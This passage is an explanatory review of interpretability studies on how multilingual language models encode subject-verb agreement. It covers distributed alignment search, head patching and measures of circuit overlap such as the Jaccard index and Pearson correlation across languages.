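*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2024 test. It tests three constructions across fifteen languages in four models: mGPT, tiny-aya-base and two sizes of Llama 3.2. One of the constructions is number agreement, which it tests in twelve languages, including English and Spanish. It leaves out Chinese, Japanese and Korean because they have no comparable agreement. A typical sentence is "The man near the cabinet", followed by "is", with "The men" and "are" as the counterpart.

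They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by trial instead of taking it from the variation in the data. Let b be the model's vector at some position for one sentence (the base), and s the vector at the same position for its counterpart (the source). With a unit vector a, DAS replaces b by

b + (s · a − b · a) a

This gives the base sentence the source's projection along a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. If the base's projection is −2.6 and the source's is 2.9, the base's becomes 2.9. The source sentence determines the size of the change, so there is no coefficient α to choose. The researchers start with a random a and adjust it so that the intervention makes the source's verb more likely. This training takes 100 steps of four sentence pairs each, and the model's weights stay fixed.

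Boguraev and colleagues learned a separate direction for each language, layer and position in the sentence. To test an English direction in Spanish, they kept the direction *a* fixed and took both *b* and *s* from Spanish sentences. If the English direction also changed the Spanish verb, the model had to be encoding number along a similar direction in both languages.

DAS needs careful controls because it optimises the effect it measures. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, it scored 10.74 in Pythia-1b, five times PCA's score, but it could also learn to link singular and plural subjects to arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give". This concern applies less to PC1, because PCA does not use the model's predictions.

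Boguraev and colleagues used arbitrary words as a control, checking whether directions learned with the real verbs also changed the preference between two unrelated words. As a second control, they tested each direction on the other two constructions. Transfer to other languages was significantly stronger than in either control, in all four models and at every position. Directions learned with "is" and "are" also worked on pairs such as "has" and "have" across languages, so they do more than swap one verb for its translation.

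The effect was weaker between languages with less similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues measured this typological distance by comparing lists of each language's syntactic properties. They then estimated how the strength of transfer changes for each standard deviation of extra distance:

| Position of the intervention | Change in transfer |
|---|---|
| Subject ("The man") | −0.577 |
| Preposition ("near") | −0.558 |
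| Second noun ("the cabinet") | −0.432 |

The scale is again logarithmic, so a decrease of this size makes the change in the odds about 35 to 44% smaller. The distance measure correlates with vocabulary overlap and the number of related words, so these figures do not show that grammar itself is responsible. The amount of training text in a language was only weakly related to how well its number-agreement direction worked in other languages (a correlation of 0.18), though this could be checked only in mGPT and with few languages.

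English and Spanish were therefore a favourable pair to test in Gemma. A direction that works between them should also have some effect in Russian or Farsi, but probably a smaller one. All twelve languages in the wider agreement test are Indo-European, so it does not cover the distant languages that Ferrando and Costa-jussà had in mind when they limited their claims.

Boguraev and colleagues cite the 2024 study among earlier work that they describe as "merely localizing behavior to components". That description is fair for the patching, which identified heads and MLPs but not what they pass on. It leaves out the steering test, in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà isolated one direction in a head's output and used it to change Spanish verbs. Boguraev and colleagues added the controls and further languages that the 2024 study lacked, though not for Gemma.

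In their 2024 study of Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà also identified the head that writes the grammatical number signal and several of the neurons that read it. A direction learned by DAS shows where in the sentence and at which layer the model holds the number, but not which head or neurons are involved. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal the complete mechanism. Neither group learned a direction with DAS at the same point in Gemma and measured its angle to PC1, which would show whether the two methods find the same signal.

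## Measuring how much of the circuit languages share

Ferrando and Costa-jussà describe Gemma's English and Spanish circuits as "highly consistent", based on comparing the patching maps for the two languages. They did not calculate a similarity score. This hardly matters for the most important head, L13H7, which ranks first in both languages. But without a score, one cannot tell whether the English circuit is closer to the Spanish one than to the Russian one, or whether two unrelated tasks in English would have looked just as similar. Later studies calculated scores for many more languages, but those scores depend heavily on what the researchers compared and how.

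### Measures and baselines

A common measure is the Jaccard index. Given a list of components for each language, it is the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Its value depends on how long the lists are. The three heads that stood out in Gemma are the same in English and Spanish, which gives a score of 1, but lists of the top 20 heads might overlap much less.

The Pearson correlation needs no cut-off, because it uses the effect of every head:

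r = Σ (a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / √( Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (b_i − b̄)² )

Here a_i and b_i are the effects of head i in the two languages, and ā and b̄ are their averages over all heads. A value of 1 means the effects have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The correlation and the Jaccard index can give very different results for the same circuits. Suppose a model has 144 heads, and one of them has an effect of 1 in both languages. Another has an effect of 0.5 in English only, a third has an effect of 0.5 in Spanish only, and the rest have no effect. The correlation is 0.80, because the strong shared head dominates it. The Jaccard index is 0.33, because only one of the three active heads is shared.

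The score also depends on which components researchers leave in. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for heads that help two large models answer questions requiring two facts, such as the capital of an athlete's home country. They moved the heads that ranked highly in all five languages into a separate, shared group, then compared the remaining heads for each language. The lists of remaining heads had an average Jaccard index of only 0.017 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.057 in Qwen 2.5 72B.

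Any score also needs a baseline, because some heads are useful for almost any text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide one in *The Same but Different*. They gave BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, unfinished texts such as one where Susan and Mary visit a bar and Susan gives a drink to someone. The model has to supply the missing name, Mary. They recorded how often each head made a sizeable contribution to the residual stream on 50 English and 50 Chinese examples. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between the two languages. The correlation was still 0.48 between this task and an unrelated English one, putting verbs in the past tense.

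The baseline for the 0.72 is therefore 0.48, not zero. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the heads shared by the two English tasks were also active in the Chinese task, and suggest that these heads may be important for a wide range of tasks. But their baseline comes from a single pair of tasks in one model, and they acknowledge that their method tends to pick up generic components, which would raise both figures.

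They also found nearly the same sequence of steps in two models with no shared training, GPT-2 small for English and a Chinese model of the same design. Evidently, two networks can arrive at the same method independently. Similar steps in two languages therefore don't show that a multilingual model uses the same parts for both. That requires checking whether the heads are the same.

### An ending that only English has

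Zhang and colleagues used the past-tense task to see what happens when the languages differ. They ran it on Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, which is stronger in Chinese than BLOOM. In English, the model had to complete sentences like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with "walked". In the Chinese version, the verb stays the same.

Three heads in layer 21 promoted the correct verb in both languages, along with related words and other forms of the same verb. Two heads in layer 19 favoured past-tense words, and the one examined most closely was often active in English but not in Chinese. Removing both heads barely changed the rank of the correct English verb but raised the incorrect present-tense form by 83 places on average, so the heads seem to work mainly by suppressing that form.

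The MLPs in the last few layers made a larger difference. When Zhang and colleagues switched them off, the model's accuracy at choosing between the two English forms fell from 97% to 47%, about chance. Chinese has only one form, so they counted how often the right verb was the model's top prediction. That share fell only from 25% to 24%, although it was low to begin with.

This pattern is weaker in Gemma, where the last MLP contributes more in Spanish than in English. In both models, the heads overlap more across languages than the late MLPs do, because the late MLPs have to produce each language's own word forms. A similarity score based only on heads could therefore overstate how much of the whole circuit the languages share.

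### Agreement in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, by Isabella Gidi and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of agreement heads so far. They tested six models: BLOOM-7B1, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. Their prompts, translated into each language, name a verb and end with a pronoun, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the pronoun.

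In these prompts, the verb changes with the subject in 24 of the 29 languages. It does not change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, and in English it changes only in the third-person singular. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose two forms differ just in the last token, and prompts that the model completed correctly. They then patched each head separately, using 50 prompts for each contrast, and measured its effect in two ways.

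The target-logit measure is the average rise in the score of the verb form that fits the clean prompt:

M_target = average of ( L_patched[clean verb] − L_corrupted[clean verb] )

The minimal-pair measure uses the logit difference, Δ = L[clean verb] − L[corrupted verb]:

M_pair = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, M_pair is the fraction of the gap between the two runs that a patch closes.

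If patching a head raises both "habla" (he speaks) and "hablan" (they speak) by 2 logits, M_target is 2 but M_pair is 0, because the difference between the two verbs hasn't changed. M_pair is therefore the better test of agreement. But it doesn't work for Swedish, where both pronouns take the same verb and there is no difference to restore. Gidi and colleagues had to use M_target for comparisons that include such languages.

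For each language, they put the effects of all heads in one list, took absolute values, and calculated the Pearson correlation with every other language's list. They compared languages only within the same model, contrast and patching direction. The table gives the average M_pair correlations among languages that conjugate their verbs.

| Pronouns contrasted | Average correlation in the two patching directions |
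|---|---|
| I / you (singular) | 0.69 and 0.63 |
| I / he | 0.60 and 0.64 |
| we / they | 0.52 and 0.50 |
| he / they | 0.56 and 0.54 |
| All contrasts | 0.59 |

The contrast between "he" and "they" is closest to the one in the Gemma study because only number changes. Its correlations of 0.54 to 0.56 are slightly below the overall average. The standard deviation over all comparisons is 0.32, so some pairs of languages have nearly identical maps while others have little in common. A correlation of 0.59 means one language's map accounts for only about a third of the variation in another's.

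With M_target, correlations among conjugating languages were lower and more variable. In every model family, correlations between conjugating and non-conjugating languages were lower still. The non-conjugating languages were not very similar to each other either, so they do not seem to share an alternative circuit.

English gives the most convincing evidence that grammar matters, because it allows a comparison within one language. In all six models, the English map was closer to the maps of the conjugating languages when the contrast involved the third-person singular, as in "I speak" and "he speaks", than when the English verb stayed the same. The shift was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM.

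Part of this shift could come from noise. When both pronouns take the same verb, patching may have only a small effect on its score, and maps of small effects tend to correlate weakly even if the same heads are involved. Comparing two maps of the same language, made from different prompts, would help measure the noise, but Gidi and colleagues do not report this comparison. They also do not use an unrelated task as a baseline for the 0.59. The comparison with non-conjugating languages cannot serve as that baseline because it uses the other measure.

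Taking absolute values has a further cost. A head that supports the right verb in one language and opposes it in another counts as equally important in both, and so makes the two maps look more alike. (Gemma's L17H7, which works against the right verb in both English and Spanish, would not cause this problem.)

Gidi and colleagues checked their results with other measures. Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the heads, gave noisier results. This would be expected if the languages mainly share a few strong heads, since the order of the many weak ones is largely accidental. For heads among the top 20 in both languages, they also compared how much attention went to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and found an average similarity of 0.93. Unrelated heads might also look similar on this measure, because it has only three categories and about 69% of the attention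 goes to "everything else".

The similarity developed during training, generally increasing from earlier to later saved versions of BLOOM-1B7. Further training to follow instructions had no consistent effect on it in the five models tested.

The study leaves out MLPs, so it has no counterpart to Gemma's neurons 2069 and 1138. Its prompts also put the pronoun right before the verb, like entries in a grammar book. A model might handle them partly by recalling conjugation tables, which would help little with a subject like "the executives that embarrassed the manager".

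### Units that respond to agreement errors

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) covered even more languages with a simpler method. The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B pairs of correct and incorrect sentences and measured each coordinate, or unit, of each layer's output. For each language, they kept the 870 units (1%) whose activity differed most clearly between correct and incorrect sentences.

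Across 90 languages, the overlap for subject-verb agreement ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech (625 of 870 units) to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. In the 1,586 pairs analysed from the 57 languages with complete descriptions of their syntax, languages with more similar syntax shared more units. Boguraev and colleagues found the same tendency when they transferred number directions between languages, so the tendency does not depend on one method.

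Unlike the 29-language comparison, this study has reference points for low and high overlap. Two random sets would share about 1% of their units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found about 1% overlap between sets obtained by randomly labelling correct English sentences "correct" and "incorrect". For the high reference point, they split the English sentences for each grammatical phenomenon in half and searched each half separately. In Gemma, the two resulting sets shared 83% of their units on average.

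On this scale, English overlapped by only 10% with Russian and 2% with Chinese, averaged over several kinds of agreement, including agreement between nouns and adjectives. Within English, units that responded to agreement errors overlapped by 13% with units that responded to odd word choices, on average over seven models. The Russian figure could therefore partly reflect a general response to sentences that seem wrong. Averaging over different kinds of agreement also makes that figure lower than a direct match of one kind would.

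These units, like those de Varda and Marelli identified in 2023, respond to errors but do not necessarily help the model choose a verb. Switching off the selected units lowered Gemma's accuracy on English grammar tests by an average of 21 percentage points, so at least some of them matter. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues call their analyses primarily correlational and say further interventions are needed to find out how much the shared units contribute to agreement.

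### Different circuits, same mechanism

A low score can also be misleading, because a search for a circuit may have several correct answers. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran the same search repeatedly in five Pythia models, mainly on a word-copying task. Their program removes the connections between components one at a time and leaves out those that hardly affect the output.

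Suppose two connections carry the same information and either would be enough. The program removes the one that seems slightly less important, and then has to keep the other. With a different sample of sentences, it may keep the one it removed before. The two circuits then look different, although the model worked the same way both times.

They repeated the main tests on English subject-verb agreement, with a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb. They varied how common the nouns were and ran three searches at each frequency level, using fresh sentences. In Pythia-1.4b, the average Jaccard index was 0.59 for circuits from the same frequency level and 0.54 for circuits from different levels. Overlap was nearly as low within a level as between levels, so the 0.54 is weak evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for common and rare nouns.

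To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections that appeared at only one frequency level to those that all levels shared. They divided the gain in accuracy at the other levels by the gain at the connections' own level. For example, if accuracy rose by 50 points at their own level and by 48 at the others, the ratio would be 0.96. The ratio ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 in the five models, so the connections that seemed specific to one level helped almost as much at the other levels.

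To check that the test does not always find such transfer, they also trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. In six models, separate checks confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The ratio in those models was about −0.06, which means that connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied word frequency, not language, and they point out that the 2024 study extracted a circuit only once per language. This is less of a problem for Ferrando and Costa-jussà than it would be for an automatic search, because they patched every head separately and never had to choose between two equivalent ones. Their maps could still vary with the sample of sentences, so before attributing a difference between English and Spanish to the language, one would want to know how much the maps from two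 English samples differ.

### Why matching maps are not enough

A map of important heads shows where a model does something, but not what it does there. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite research on the task with Susan and Mary, which found that the same head carried different signals depending on how the sentence was worded.

In Gemma 2B, the steering test suggests that L13H7 sends a similar signal in English and Spanish. A more direct test would be to patch between languages, taking the head's output at the end of "The executives that embarrassed the manager" and inserting it at the end of a Spanish sentence with a singular subject. If the model then preferred "eran" to "era", the rest of the circuit could use the English signal. Unlike steering, this requires no choice of direction or strength. Bayat Makou and colleagues did something similar in the copying task, exchanging the whole residual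 stream at the last position between frequency levels. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted values at least 94% of the time.

Another test would keep only the English circuit, replace everything else with values from corrupted sentences, and measure how well the model still handles Spanish. The result depends on whether researchers keep only the connections they found or every connection that leaves the selected components. In the copying task, keeping every such connection raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points. An English circuit tested that way could appear to work in Spanish because of connections outside the circuit.

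### From English to other languages

A finding about agreement in English is most likely to hold in languages that also mark agreement on the verb and have similar syntax. Spanish meets both conditions, but Turkish and Hindi meet only the first. Being related to English is not enough, since Swedish is also Germanic but its verbs do not change with the subject. Gidi and colleagues found that languages of this kind had less similar maps.

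For agreement, findings about the heads that carry the subject's number should transfer better than findings about the late MLPs. This may not apply to other tasks. When Kim and colleagues patched whole layers on their two-fact questions, the effects of the MLPs were nearly the same for every pair of languages, but the effects of the attention layers differed.

How much of a circuit languages share also depends on the model. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared retrieval heads, which copy relevant details from earlier in a text, across English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. All five languages shared 58% of these heads in Qwen2.5-7B but only 42% in Phi3.5-3B, where a fifth of the heads were specific to English.

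The first check is whether the model can do the task in the other language. If it cannot, a failed transfer is not evidence about whether the two languages share parts of the circuit. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) ran this check for classifiers that detect ungrammatical sentences. Before testing English-trained classifiers on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese, it confirmed that classifiers trained within each language performed better than chance.

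The next step is to compare an English intervention with one developed in the target language. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) did this for figures of speech such as metaphors, steering each language with its own direction and with directions from other languages. For Gemma, one would steer Spanish sentences with a Spanish direction for grammatical number, then with the English direction, and measure how much of the Spanish direction's effect the English one achieves.

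Intervening on the parts of a circuit that languages share can be useful even if much of the circuit is specific to each language. Kim and colleagues strengthened the shared group of heads on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected up to 51.7% of the failures without further training.

Strengthening a shared component can also make agreement worse. For example, amplifying Gemma's neuron 2069 might improve agreement in English but worsen it for Italian verbs such as "sembrano". The check in the new language therefore has to include more verbs than the few used to find the circuit.
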